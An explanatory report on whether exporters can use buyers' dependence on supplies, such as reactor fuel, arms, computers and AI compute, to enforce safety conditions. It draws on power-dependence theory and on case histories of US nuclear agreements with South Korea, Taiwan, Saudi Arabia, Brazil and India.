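# Has dependence on a supplier let exporters impose safety conditions on buyers?

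## How dependence on a supplier can turn into control over the buyer

Exporters sell some goods under safety conditions, which are terms limiting how the buyer uses, guards or passes on the goods long after delivery. For example, a country that buys reactor fuel promises not to use it in bombs, and an air force that buys fighters promises not to pass them to a third country. The exporter has no police force in the buyer's country to enforce these promises, but it does control whether the buyer gets more fuel, spare parts and repairs, or keeps its account open. Exporters have relied on the buyer's need for these things to enforce safety conditions. Four trades offer evidence on whether this works.

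In the 1950s, the United States began supplying other countries with reactors and enriched uranium in return for promises of peaceful use and access for inspectors. Arms exporters set terms for how buyers store, use and resell weapons that may need the maker's parts for decades. During the Cold War, Western governments allowed the sale of some powerful computers to the Soviet Union and its allies on terms that included inspection visits and limits on spare parts. Cloud companies, and now companies that sell access to AI models, write conditions into their terms of use and can close the accounts of customers who break them. Several proposals would go further and have compute providers, which rent out or operate the chips behind AI models, oversee the developers who train those models.

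### Accidents, theft and misuse

"Safety" has several meanings in these contracts. Some conditions aim to prevent accidents, such as a requirement to train reactor operators. The buyer usually wants this too, since its own people live nearest the reactor, and its main reason to skimp is cost. Other conditions protect the goods through locks, serial numbers, counts of fuel rods, or a ban on resale without the supplier's approval. A buyer may break these through carelessness, or for the money or favour that a resale would bring. Still others forbid certain uses, such as making weapons material in a civilian reactor or doing weapons research on a computer sold for weather forecasting. The buyer may have wanted the goods for exactly that use, which gives it a strong reason both to break the condition and to hide the breach.

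A supplier may do well on one of these aims and badly on another. It can know where every fuel rod is without knowing whether the operators follow emergency procedures. Similarly, an inspector can confirm that a computer is still in the room specified by the contract, but this does not show what calculations it ran the night before.

### Power as the other side's need

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson criticized scholars for treating power as an attribute of a person or group. He argued that the statement "X has power" is empty unless we add over whom. In his account, B's dependence on A increases with how much B wants something A can provide, and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere, counting whatever B would lose by switching. Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set it equal to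 B's dependence on A (Pab = Dba). In one of his examples, a home builder who needs a loan depends more on a lender the more they want the house, and less as other lenders become available.

The lender also needs borrowers, so a second equation describes the borrower's power over the lender (Pba = Dab). The stronger party's advantage is the difference between the two parties' power. Emerson thought an unequal relation was unstable because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage, which pushes the weaker party to reduce it. He derived four ways to do this. In a supply contract, the buyer can stop wanting the good, find another source, make the supplier value the relationship more, or join with other buyers so that the supplier has nobody else to sell to.

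Emerson also described an outcome he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its own values until it no longer minds the demand, but the imbalance remains. This may be the best result available to an exporter, because a buyer that has come to see a condition as normal practice will keep to it without any threat.

Emerson defined power as a potential that shows only when A demands something B would rather not do. Measuring it requires finding a change in B's conduct that A's demand caused. This standard is hard to meet in the history of export conditions, because a buyer that never wanted a bomb will keep a promise not to build one whatever its supplier does. Emerson also drew mainly on research into small groups, although he gave "respect for treaties" among nations as one form of dependence.

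Albert Hirschman had already applied similar reasoning to states in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that trade gives a government influence because the government can interrupt it, and that the influence is greatest over partners who would find the interruption hardest to bear. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) credits Hirschman with stressing the dependence that arises when a country concentrates its trade on a few large partners, and with an index of that concentration.

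Hirschman's theory depended on how well a country could replace a lost trading partner, but his data recorded only how much countries traded. In *Economic Power in International Trade*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) try to account for replacement by simulation. Using a table of eighty economies and fifty industries, they cut the trade between each pair of countries in turn, let buyers and sellers partly reroute the lost trade, and compared the two countries' losses. In the median pair, one country loses more than four times as much as the other, and only one pair in seven has nearly equal losses. The trade balance between the two countries explains almost none of this difference. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity if their trade with the United States were cut, while the United States would lose about one percent or less in either case.

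These estimates measure the short-run harm from a break in all trade at once, with prices held fixed. A supplier of one good may be in a much stronger or weaker position than the totals suggest. For example, a country with a modest economy can have the only factory that makes a particular part.

### Seeing and blocking

A supplier can punish a breach by withholding a good only if it learns of the breach. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) distinguish between monitoring others and excluding them in networks where most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub may be able to read what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. It may also be able to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

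A government that can collect information from a network cannot always cut others off from it. Banks send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging cooperative based in Belgium that served about 11,000 institutions by 2016. The United States, together with its European allies, could obtain information from SWIFT and have banks expelled from it. On the internet, Farrell and Newman found, American agencies collected enormous amounts of information because so much traffic ran through American companies and cables. But the United States did not cut other countries off, because it had no domestic institutions for doing so and several administrations thought an open network served American interests better. The United States had a central position in both networks, but what it could do with that position depended on its law and policy.

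Farrell and Newman distinguish their theory from the older idea of one country depending on another for a particular good, which describes most of the arrangements in the four trades. Two of their concepts, which this report calls visibility and leverage, are still useful there. Visibility is what a supplier can learn about the buyer's conduct after the sale. Leverage is the supplier's ability to change that conduct by withholding something or threatening to. A seller of rifles may have little of either. A cloud company can punish a customer within minutes by closing its account, but it may know little about what the customer is computing.

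### When a buyer complies

A simple inequality puts visibility and leverage together. Let G be what the buyer gains from a breach. Let L be what it loses from a cut-off, meaning a stop to deliveries, spare parts, maintenance or service, until it has a substitute, which may be another supplier, a home-made version or a stockpile. Let p be the chance that the supplier both sees the breach and punishes it. A buyer that weighs only these things complies when

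p × L > G.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supply is worth 10 a month to the buyer and that a breach would bring it 30.

| Chance that the supplier sees and punishes (p) | Months to find a substitute | Loss from a cut-off (L) | Expected loss (p × L) | Buyer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 120 | 60 | complies |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 10 | breaches |
| 0.1 | 12 | 120 | 12 | breaches |

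Better inspection could remedy only one of the two failures. If the supplier detects and punishes only one breach in ten, and the buyer needs a year to find a substitute, the buyer will comply once inspection raises p, the chance that a breach is detected and punished, above 0.25. Inspection won't help if the buyer can replace the supplier in two months, because the buyer would gain 30 from the breach and lose just 20 even if punishment were certain.

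Arms control researchers reason similarly. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes mathematical models in which an inspector faces a party that may want to break a rule and will plan the breach strategically. In slides for an International Atomic Energy Agency conference, Krieger and colleagues apply the idea to nuclear safeguards, the accounting and inspection that aim to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. They call safeguards effective if legal behaviour is the state's equilibrium strategy, meaning that the state has nothing to gain by departing from it. By this definition, a regime can succeed without catching anyone, so its success is hard to distinguish from a buyer's lack of interest in cheating.

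*Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a critical time, the longest an inspector can take to detect illegal activity if the agreement is to achieve its purpose. A supplier that discovers a resale two years late can still stop the spare parts, but the weapons are already gone. The buyer may also have used those two years to arrange another source, making L smaller by the time the supplier imposes the punishment.

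L depends mainly on the available substitutes. Clayton and colleagues build their model around a similar limit, that a target gives in only if complying would leave it no worse off than losing access. They find that a supplier's power grows disproportionately as it nears control of the whole market. A supplier with 95 percent of an input has much more power than one with 85 percent, because being able to get another 10 percent elsewhere would let a medium-sized country hold out. Edward Fishman likewise argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a government needs a near monopoly, not just market leadership. One of his examples is Nvidia, which has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips.

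Market share doesn't measure the work of switching suppliers, though. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a buyer who finds an equivalent chip may still have to rewrite software and retrain engineers. A supplier can also lengthen L by providing cheap and reliable supply, which gives buyers little reason to maintain an alternative.

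The inequality assumes that a compliant buyer will keep its supply. If the supplier might stop deliveries anyway over an unrelated quarrel, compliance does less to protect the buyer. If the chance of a cut-off is 0.5 after a breach and 0.3 without one, a breach adds only 0.2 to the risk and 24 to the expected loss on a year's supply, and the buyer who complied in the first row of the table no longer does. A government that thinks its survival depends on a nuclear weapon may also put G so high that no fuel contract could outweigh it.

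### When a supplier carries out the threat

So far, p has combined the chance that a supplier sees a breach with the chance that it punishes a breach it has seen. A supplier that sees eight breaches in ten but punishes only one in eight of those has a p of 0.1, the same as a supplier that sees one breach in ten and punishes every one it sees. Buyers therefore have reason to study a supplier's willingness to punish as closely as they study its inspectors.

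A buyer will believe the threat only if the supplier would lose less by carrying it out than by tolerating the breach. The supplier's loss can last longer than the buyer's. Take the same invented contract and suppose that the supplier makes a profit of 3 a month on it. The buyer's loss stops at 120 after a year, when its substitute comes on line. The supplier may have lost the customer for good, which over ten years means 360 in lost profit unless it can sell the goods to somebody else. Any damage to an alliance would add to that loss. So the lopsided dependence that Bhattathiripad and Veetil measure does not by itself make a threat believable. The United States might hurt Canada ten times as much as itself and still judge one percent of its own economy too much to lose over a broken condition.

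Buyers are more likely to believe a threat of a smaller penalty, such as delaying an upgrade or withholding one type of part, because the supplier loses little by carrying it out. But the buyer also loses less from a smaller penalty.

Each time an exporter cuts off a buyer, other buyers have a reason to look for substitutes. Even a threat can have this effect. When Western governments talked of expelling Russia from SWIFT in 2014, Vladimir Putin said that more countries were setting up alternative payment systems and that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Farrell and Newman report that the American decision to bar the Chinese firm ZTE from its suppliers appears to have made China's government reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, a dominant country can therefore gain by committing to coerce less, because buyers who fear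 coercion less also spend less on reducing their dependence. An exporter that wants to keep its leverage for safety conditions has a similar reason to keep those conditions few and predictable, and to avoid using the same leverage in trade disputes.

### What to ask of each case

The first step in judging one of these arrangements is to find out what the supplier could see. The contract's list of inspection rights is a poor guide to this. However often inspections took place, they raised p only if a visit, report or log would have looked different had the buyer been cheating.

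The next question is what the supplier could withhold and how much doing so would harm the supplier itself. The answer needs to specify a length of time, because a halt in fuel deliveries would affect a country with a month's stock much sooner than one with five years' worth.

The best evidence that the exporter changed a buyer's conduct is a case where the buyer wanted to do something, was threatened, and stopped. A buyer that signed the terms and then kept to them is weaker evidence, because it may never have wanted to do otherwise. The exporter's terms may also have deterred some governments from buying in the first place, and left little evidence of it.

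## What the United States asked of buyers of nuclear fuel, and who complied

Most power reactors cannot run on natural uranium. Only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that keeps the chain reaction going, and light-water reactors, the most common type, need about 3 percent. Enrichment, the process that raises this share, is difficult, and Neff and Jacoby (1979) noted in *Nuclear Fuel Assurance* that only a few countries had developed it commercially. The United States had a long head start because it had built three enormous enrichment plants for its bombs, and by the mid-1960s it had far more capacity than its weapons needed. Britain and France had only small plants, also built for weapons. Until Soviet and then European sellers entered the market in the 1970s, Western governments that wanted enriched fuel got nearly all of it from the United States.

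An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if its operators run the uranium through for longer. Reactors turn some of their uranium into plutonium. Reprocessing, the chemical treatment of spent fuel, extracts that plutonium for use in new fuel or in a weapon. So a buyer that acquired an enrichment or reprocessing plant would gain both a way to make bomb material and at least a partial substitute for American fuel.

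A fuel embargo works slowly, even though operators replace between a fifth and a third of a reactor's fuel about once a year and fuel made for one reactor generally doesn't fit another. Neff and Jacoby estimated that most of the major nuclear countries could keep their reactors running for three to six years after losing their supply of natural uranium, and for up to several years after losing enrichment, because they had large stocks and a long production line. A government that had three years of fuel in store and could build a bomb in two would have little to fear from an embargo alone. The threat is more serious for a country still building its first reactor, because it has no stock and a first load of fuel takes about three years to produce.

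### One sale, step by step

A country without nuclear weapons that wants to buy an American reactor and its fuel first needs a cooperation agreement with the United States, known as a 123 agreement after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that sets its terms. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that favours strict terms, lists nine conditions that the buyer must accept. The president must also determine that the agreement poses no unreasonable risk to American security. Congress then has ninety days of continuous session to review the agreement, which takes effect unless both houses pass a resolution to block it that survives a presidential veto.

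The buyer must put all its nuclear material, including material from other countries, under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the American material must stay under safeguards permanently. These safeguards provide most of the formal visibility into the buyer's nuclear activities, but to the IAEA rather than the seller. Under a standard agreement, inspectors visit places where the government has declared nuclear material. In the early 1990s, the discovery of secret weapons work in Iraq and North Korea showed how much these inspections could miss. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit related sites that hold no nuclear material, take environmental samples over wide areas and ask for access to undeclared places. The protocol is in force in 144 states, but American law does not make it a condition of a 123 agreement.

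Once the reactor is running, the supplier can exercise consent rights, which are contractual rights to approve or refuse later steps. The buyer needs American consent to reprocess the spent fuel, enrich the uranium further or send either to a third country. These rights also cover material that the buyer produces with the American equipment, so a buyer that finds another fuel supplier is still bound by them. The United States can consent in advance, as it did for Japan's reprocessing of spent fuel from its civilian programme.

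If the buyer explodes a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement, the United States may demand the return of the material and equipment it supplied. The demand would be hard to enforce if the buyer's government refused. Spent fuel is intensely radioactive and has to travel in casks weighing many tonnes, so the United States would need help from the officials who had broken the agreement. The clause is more useful as a legal ground for ending the trade.

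Fuel exports also need a licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has issued since 1975. The other terms are settled at the outset, but the United States makes new licensing decisions as the buyer needs more fuel. It can delay a shipment without ending the agreement, a penalty small enough for the buyer to believe it would be imposed.

Many of these terms took their present form in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which Congress passed after India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a civilian reactor. Before then, an American agreement might require safeguards only on what the United States had supplied, so the buyer could run a second, uninspected programme. The Act made safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities a condition of export and gave existing customers about two years to accept them. It also required the president to renegotiate older agreements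 to include stronger consent rights. If a buyer tested a device or seriously violated safeguards, exports had to stop unless the president waived the cut-off. Congress was trying to make punishment more certain, which means raising p in the earlier inequality.

Neff and Jacoby warned a year later that customers might take the new conditions as a sign that American supply had become less reliable. This would give them a reason to build the enrichment and reprocessing plants that the conditions were meant to discourage.

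### South Korea and the French plant

By the time the Act passed, the United States had already used threats to stop South Korea from buying a reprocessing plant. President Park Chung-hee had started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the Nixon administration withdrew one of the two American divisions that helped defend the country. In 1975, South Korea contracted with a French company for a small reprocessing plant. The purchase was not secret, and the plant would have been under IAEA safeguards. American officials inferred the plant's purpose from intelligence and from what embassy staff heard in Seoul, not from information they were entitled to under a fuel contract.

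Washington asked Park's government to cancel its purchase of a French plant. When it resisted, the Americans held up an Export-Import Bank loan for Kori-2, South Korea's second power reactor. Declassified State Department cables show that the US ambassador, Richard Sneider, wanted Park to face the risk of losing not only access to American nuclear technology and finance but also the country's political and military partnership with the United States. Canada, which was negotiating to sell South Korea a reactor, made the sale conditional on dropping the French plant. France did not insist on its contract, and South Korea gave up the purchase in January 1976.

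This case meets the standard set earlier for good evidence, since the buyer wanted something, heard a threat and stopped. It is less clear how much of the effect came from fuel. South Korea's first power reactor did not enter commercial operation until 1978, so an embargo in 1976 would not have reduced the country's electricity supply. It would have stranded a very expensive construction project, and the loss of American credit would have endangered the reactors planned to follow. Canada's position also mattered, because its reactors burn natural uranium and could have freed South Korea from dependence on American enrichment.

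Military protection mattered far more to Park than any of this. About 40,000 American troops remained in the country, and nobody else could replace them. In *The Two Koreas* (1997), the journalist Don Oberdorfer reports that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told his South Korean counterpart in May 1976 that the United States would review the two countries' entire relationship if South Korea kept seeking nuclear weapons. But threatening to leave was awkward, because Park wanted the bomb largely out of fear that the Americans would go, and each hint of departure strengthened that motive. The loan was easier to use as a threat, since withholding it would do Washington little harm and would not weaken the defence of Seoul. Most likely, Park took the warning seriously because of the alliance, and the threat to the reactor loan made it immediate. Fuel was probably a minor part of the nuclear package.

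South Korea suspended its weapons work in December 1976, almost a year after cancelling the plant, according to a 1978 CIA assessment that has since been declassified. In 2004 it told the IAEA that its scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000, without declaring either at the time. The quantities were far too small for a weapon, but neither the American agreement nor the inspections had revealed the work when it happened.

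### Taiwan in 1977 and 1988

Taiwan is a better test of whether supplying nuclear goods gives a country leverage. It had a large Canadian research reactor of the same type that produced the plutonium for India's test, and its nuclear institute was building up the means to reprocess the spent fuel. Canada recognized Beijing in 1970, as many other governments did during that decade, so Taiwan had few potential suppliers of nuclear goods other than the United States. All six power reactors it was building or planning were American.

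In 1976, after intelligence and inspections raised suspicions, the United States protested and Taiwan promised not to reprocess spent fuel. American experts who visited soon afterwards were not reassured. In 1977, as a condition of continued nuclear cooperation, the Carter administration demanded that Taiwan dismantle its reprocessing facilities and shut down the research reactor until the two governments agreed on the reactor's future. Taiwan complied, and the reactor later restarted under tighter restrictions.

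About ten years later, the institute tried again. David Albright and Corey Gay's *Taiwan: Nuclear Nightmare Averted* (1998) describes how it began building new shielded rooms suitable for separating plutonium. The institute's deputy director, Chang Hsien-yi, had been working for the CIA, and he left for the United States in January 1988. American officials then pressed Taiwan to close the research reactor permanently, and it did so within weeks. Taiwan also gave up the reactor's heavy water and continued sending its spent fuel to the United States, so the return of material can work when the buyer's government cooperates.

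In 1977 Taiwan had no power reactor in commercial operation, and it still had a defence treaty with the United States. By 1988 the treaty was gone, though Taiwan still relied on American arms and the hope of American help. All six of its power reactors were running and produced well over a third of its electricity, so a fuel embargo would have hurt much more than in 1977, though not immediately. But the threat of an embargo cannot be cleanly separated from the military tie, because Taiwan's leaders could not have expected to lose the fuel supply and keep military support on the old terms.

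Compliance in 1977 also didn't settle the question. The institute kept its reactor and staff, and some of its leaders evidently remained interested in a bomb. In 1988 the United States had a well-placed spy, which a fuel supplier cannot count on having.

### The programmes that never began

South Korea and Taiwan are visible successes, but the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that most successes are invisible. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he found that sanctions since the late 1970s had failed to stop weapons programmes already under way but had deterred other governments from starting them. He dates this deterrent effect to when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible through legislation. Laws of 1976 and 1977 cut off economic and military aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology outside certain limits, and the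 1978 Act added the nuclear export rules.

The argument is that sanctions fall mostly on the governments they are least likely to stop. A government that depends heavily on the United States will be deterred by the threat of sanctions from starting a weapons programme, while one with little to lose will start anyway and continue under sanctions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty governments consider a weapons programme. Fifteen depend on the United States and drop the idea because of the threat. The other five go ahead, and sanctions stop only one. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will report a success rate of one in five, although the policy restrained sixteen of the twenty governments.

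Miller tested this on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, using measures of their economic and security dependence on the United States. He also listed the occasions when the United States had imposed nonproliferation sanctions, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), reports that dependent states became less likely to pursue weapons once the sanctions policies existed, and that this deterrence accounts for most of the decline in proliferation. According to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

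In the thesis, Miller concludes that a threat of sanctions can stop a programme already under way if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated how likely sanctions were. South Korea and Taiwan fit this theory because they started before the threat was credible, misjudged the risk, and could still change course. Later governments knew what to expect, so the ones that went ahead had already decided that they could withstand sanctions.

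The most serious objection is that dependent countries may have had other reasons to forgo nuclear weapons. The political scientist Etel Solingen argued in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) that leaders who stake their survival on foreign trade and investment tend to avoid nuclear weapons, because a weapons programme drives away the business they need. Their countries would also trade heavily with the United States, and so be counted as dependent in the data. An American ally may also abstain because it already has American protection. In either case, dependence and restraint would be correlated even if nobody had threatened sanctions.

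Miller's comparison over time is a partial answer. South Korea and Taiwan were already trading nations under American protection in the early 1970s, and both started programmes anyway. Sanctions may explain what changed afterwards, but in the same years more countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the main nuclear exporters began to coordinate their rules. Too few programmes started in any decade for statistics to separate these causes cleanly. Reviewers of Miller's later book were still mostly persuaded. Julia MacDonald, in ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, called his case for the role of sanctions from the mid-1970s convincing.

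Even if Miller is right, his finding is weak evidence about fuel specifically. The dependence he measured includes trade and military ties, and under the laws he credits, countries risked losing aid as well as nuclear exports. His result supports the claim that a superpower can deter its clients from seeking a bomb, but it is much weaker evidence that a company or country selling one important input could do the same.

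### When suppliers compete

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Eliza Gheorghe argues that buyers get sensitive technology more easily when many suppliers compete for their business, because they can play suppliers off against each other. The great powers try to prevent this by limiting what they and others sell. According to Gheorghe, they are most likely to succeed when one power dominates the world and least likely when there are several, and intense rivalry among them lowers their chances further.

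Washington's threats against South Korea were effective partly because Canada joined in and France gave up its contract to sell a reprocessing plant. In December 1976, France announced that it would sign no further contracts to export such plants. If France had fought for the sale and offered to finance the reactors as well, Park would have lost less by defying Washington.

Gheorghe's and Miller's arguments lead to different expectations about the present. If the main threat was always the loss of American trade and protection, the United States can lose reactor sales and keep most of its influence over its allies, but if control depends on the market, each lost sale reduces that influence. Brennan (2025) takes the second view in *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Dominance*. He writes that Russia and China are attracting customers with state finance and faster decisions, and that Russia's willingness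 to take back spent fuel particularly appeals to buyers. With a small share of the market, the United States would have fewer ways to influence what buyers do. Brennan also points out that some proposed small reactors would come with a sealed core that lasts for the reactor's lifetime. Because the buyer would never need to refuel, inspectors would have fewer chances to check the fuel, and the supplier would have no later shipments to withhold.

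### Saudi Arabia

The United States demanded much less of Saudi Arabia than of the United Arab Emirates. In 2009 the Emirates accepted a permanent ban on enrichment and reprocessing, which became known as the "gold standard". Talks with Saudi Arabia went on for more than a decade and, according to the Arms Control Association, stalled because the Saudis would neither adopt the Additional Protocol nor give up enrichment and reprocessing. The Trump administration dropped both demands in the agreement that the two countries signed in July 2026.

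The new agreement provides for a two-year joint study of enrichment. If both governments then agree in writing, enrichment could go ahead at up to 5 percent, and after a further study at up to 20 percent, a level at which most of the work needed to reach weapons grade is already done. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, explains that one option is for the United States to build and run the plant itself and keep Saudi staff away from the technology. She also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could still enrich after ten years, on its own or with another partner. Washington would then keep its consent right over American material, but the right would lose much of its purpose.

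A separate bilateral agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia replaces the Additional Protocol. It gives IAEA inspectors access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and lets them take environmental samples. These powers are useful but apply only at "covered sites", where the two countries are working together. The Arms Control Association reads the text to mean that inspectors could not demand to see an undeclared site elsewhere. The agreement would therefore help inspectors notice material leaving a plant they already watch, but would do little to reveal a plant that nobody had told them about. The Saudi crown prince has said publicly that his country would seek a bomb if Iran built one.

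Competition could explain the softer terms, though the Arms Control Association doubts that rival suppliers would have offered what Washington did. Saudi Arabia had invited bids for its first two power reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*, an Associated Press article, describes a document in which the administration argued that earlier inaction had let competitors put American industry at a disadvantage. However, neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology. Russia likes to sell reactors with fuel for life, which gives it a commercial reason to keep its customers from making their own. If the association is right, the United States gave up a condition before competition forced it to.

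The concession may also spread. Brennan notes that the Emirates can renegotiate their own agreement if the United States offers a neighbour better terms.

The day after announcing the deal, President Trump said that it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognized Israel. This condition had nothing to do with nuclear safety and does not appear in the deal's text. Miller (2019) had advised American governments to put nonproliferation ahead of other disputes with a country and to lift sanctions promptly once it complied. A buyer has less reason to keep its nuclear promises if it could still lose its supply over Israel.

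In October, two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, introduced a resolution to block the agreement. On 1 December they expected a vote within days, but Zengerle's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) reported that the resolution was unlikely to pass. AGSI, in *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), expected the agreement to take effect later in December, but noted that the Democrats, who won both houses in November, could still make it hard to carry out.

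### South Korea asks again

South Korea still needs American consent for the technology it tried to buy in 1975. Its current 123 agreement with the United States took effect in November 2015 and runs for twenty years. It allows enrichment below 20 percent if a high-level commission of the two governments approves. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* records that Washington turned down Seoul's requests until November 2025, in line with a policy that both American parties had long supported. The consent right worked as intended, and South Korea accepted it for decades despite having a large and advanced nuclear industry.

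In November 2025 the United States and South Korea published a joint fact sheet that changed the American position. As quoted in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* (2025), the United States now "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, within the existing agreement and American law. The fact sheet also covered nuclear-powered submarines, tariffs and $350 billion of South Korean investment. ROK-US Policy Brief's *Operationalizing U.S.–ROK Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) suggests that South Korea may want a new agreement soon.

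The talks began in early June 2026 and had effectively stalled by November. Ji (2026), in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, reported that South Korea's National Security Office blamed the stall on delays in the promised investments. The fact sheet does not make the nuclear talks legally conditional on the investments, but in practice Washington is using its consent right, which was meant to keep weapons material scarce, as leverage for investment.

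South Korea also has more to bargain with than it did in 1976. It builds reactors at home and abroad, while the United States has trouble building any. An American official told reporters in Seoul in October that Korean companies were "almost mandatory" partners in the planned nuclear expansion, according to Park (2026), in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*. The official also said that Washington had put about $3 billion into enrichment capacity to supply reactors at home and overseas. The United States needs this capacity because its law will bar Russian reactor fuel after 2028 and it already struggles to meet its own demand for enriched uranium.

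## Nuclear buyers who refused the terms or found other fuel

South Korea and Taiwan gave up their plans partly because no other country could protect them. The United States had less leverage over Brazil, India, South Africa and Western Europe, although all four relied on it for enriched uranium when their disputes began. Brazil ordered an enrichment plant from West Germany, India refused full inspection for decades, South Africa learned to enrich uranium itself, and Western Europe declined to renegotiate its agreements.

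### Brazil and the closed order books

Brazil's quarrel began with a shortage of American capacity to enrich uranium. Until 1973, a foreign utility could contract with the United States to enrich all the uranium a reactor needed for up to thirty years, and could request extra at 180 days' notice. A new type of contract then bound customers to fixed quantities for ten years. They had to sign eight years before the first delivery and make an advance payment. After the Arab oil embargo that autumn, utilities rushed to order reactors, and by July 1974 they had booked all the capacity of the American enrichment plants. A month later the United States stopped taking orders and took no more for almost four years.

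The closure, the harsher contracts and slow export licensing had shaken foreign confidence before Congress passed the 1978 Act, according to *Evaluation Of Selected Features Of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law And Policy* (1980), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress.

Brazil was building its first power reactor, bought from the American company Westinghouse, and wanted several more, but Washington would no longer guarantee the fuel for them. In June 1975, less than a year after the order books closed, Brazil agreed to buy up to eight reactors from West Germany, along with an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. This was a serious loss for American companies, which had won 86 percent of the non-communist world's reactor exports between 1970 and 1973. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy*, another report from 1980, concluded that Washington's limits on exporting enrichment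 technology and its control over reprocessing had contributed to the loss.

Only after the sale, the Ford and Carter administrations urged West Germany and Brazil to drop the enrichment and reprocessing plants. Both governments refused, though West Germany promised in 1977 to export no more reprocessing plants. By then the United States had little left to withhold from Brazil except fuel for one unfinished reactor.

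Brazil found a new supplier within a year, but getting any fuel from the deal took far longer. The German enrichment process never worked well enough for commercial use, and Brazil completed only one of the eight reactors, in 2000. Its navy developed centrifuges in a secret programme that no inspector saw until the 1990s. Brazil's military had wanted enrichment since the 1950s, so the closed order books probably gave it a good argument for work it would have pursued anyway.

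### Fuel for Tarapur

India depended on American fuel for only one power station, Tarapur, north of Bombay. Its two American reactors needed enriched uranium, but India designed most of its nuclear programme around natural uranium, which it mined at home. If Tarapur had shut down, factories in western India would have gone short of electricity, but the weapons work would have continued.

In the 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply all of Tarapur's fuel for thirty years. It also lent India money for the station at 0.75 percent interest, repayable over forty years. India promised to use only American fuel there, to let inspectors check it, to keep it for peaceful purposes, and not to reprocess it without American consent.

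The Canadian research reactor that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test most likely contained American heavy water. India had promised to use both the reactor and the heavy water peacefully, and it described the test as a peaceful explosion. The United States obtained an explicit promise that Tarapur's fuel would be used only at Tarapur, and continued to supply it.

The 1978 Act went much further, demanding inspections at all of a buyer's nuclear plants. India replied that it would accept such inspections when every other country did, including those with nuclear weapons. Its foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the Lok Sabha in 1981 that the United States could not apply a domestic law retroactively to an agreement with the force of a treaty.

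The Act also let the president approve exports that did not meet its condition. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found in May 1980 that two annual shipments did not meet the law's requirements, the decision passed to President Carter, who approved them in June. Congress could stop him only if both houses voted against the shipments. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the votes records that the House rejected them by 298 to 98, but the Senate allowed them by 48 to 46.

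Carter's main difficulty was the fuel already in India. Tarapur's spent fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about a hundred bombs if each needed ten kilograms, as the American arms control agency estimated. India said its promises about this material would bind it only while the United States kept its promise to deliver fuel. Carter argued in his message to Congress, which ThePrint quotes, that the exports would deny India grounds to claim that the United States had broken the agreement first. In Emerson's terms, India had gained power over the United States, and each new shipment increased that power.

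American witnesses disagreed about how badly India needed the two shipments. In a memorandum printed with the U.S. Senate hearings of June 1980, a State Department lawyer wrote that earlier delays had forced Tarapur to run below capacity and that its fresh fuel had almost run out by August 1979. Henry Rowen, a professor at Stanford, believed Tarapur had enough fuel for several more years. In either case, the delays did not move India closer to accepting full inspection.

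In 1981 the Reagan administration told India that it could not keep supplying the fuel. In July 1982 it proposed that France take over, as Rao told the Rajya Sabha that October. France did not yet require its customers to open all their plants to inspection. *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"*, a historian's paper on American concessions to India, traces the idea to late 1979, when Washington was looking for a supplier that was neither American nor Soviet. The first French fuel arrived in May 1983, ten months after the proposal and five years after the Act. The United States found India another supplier because it feared losing India's promises about the fuel already supplied more than it wanted to punish India for refusing the terms.

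The new arrangement also left open the old dispute over whether India could reprocess the spent fuel. An Indian editorial, *Making A Mess*, complained that India had released the Americans from their duty to supply without first settling it.

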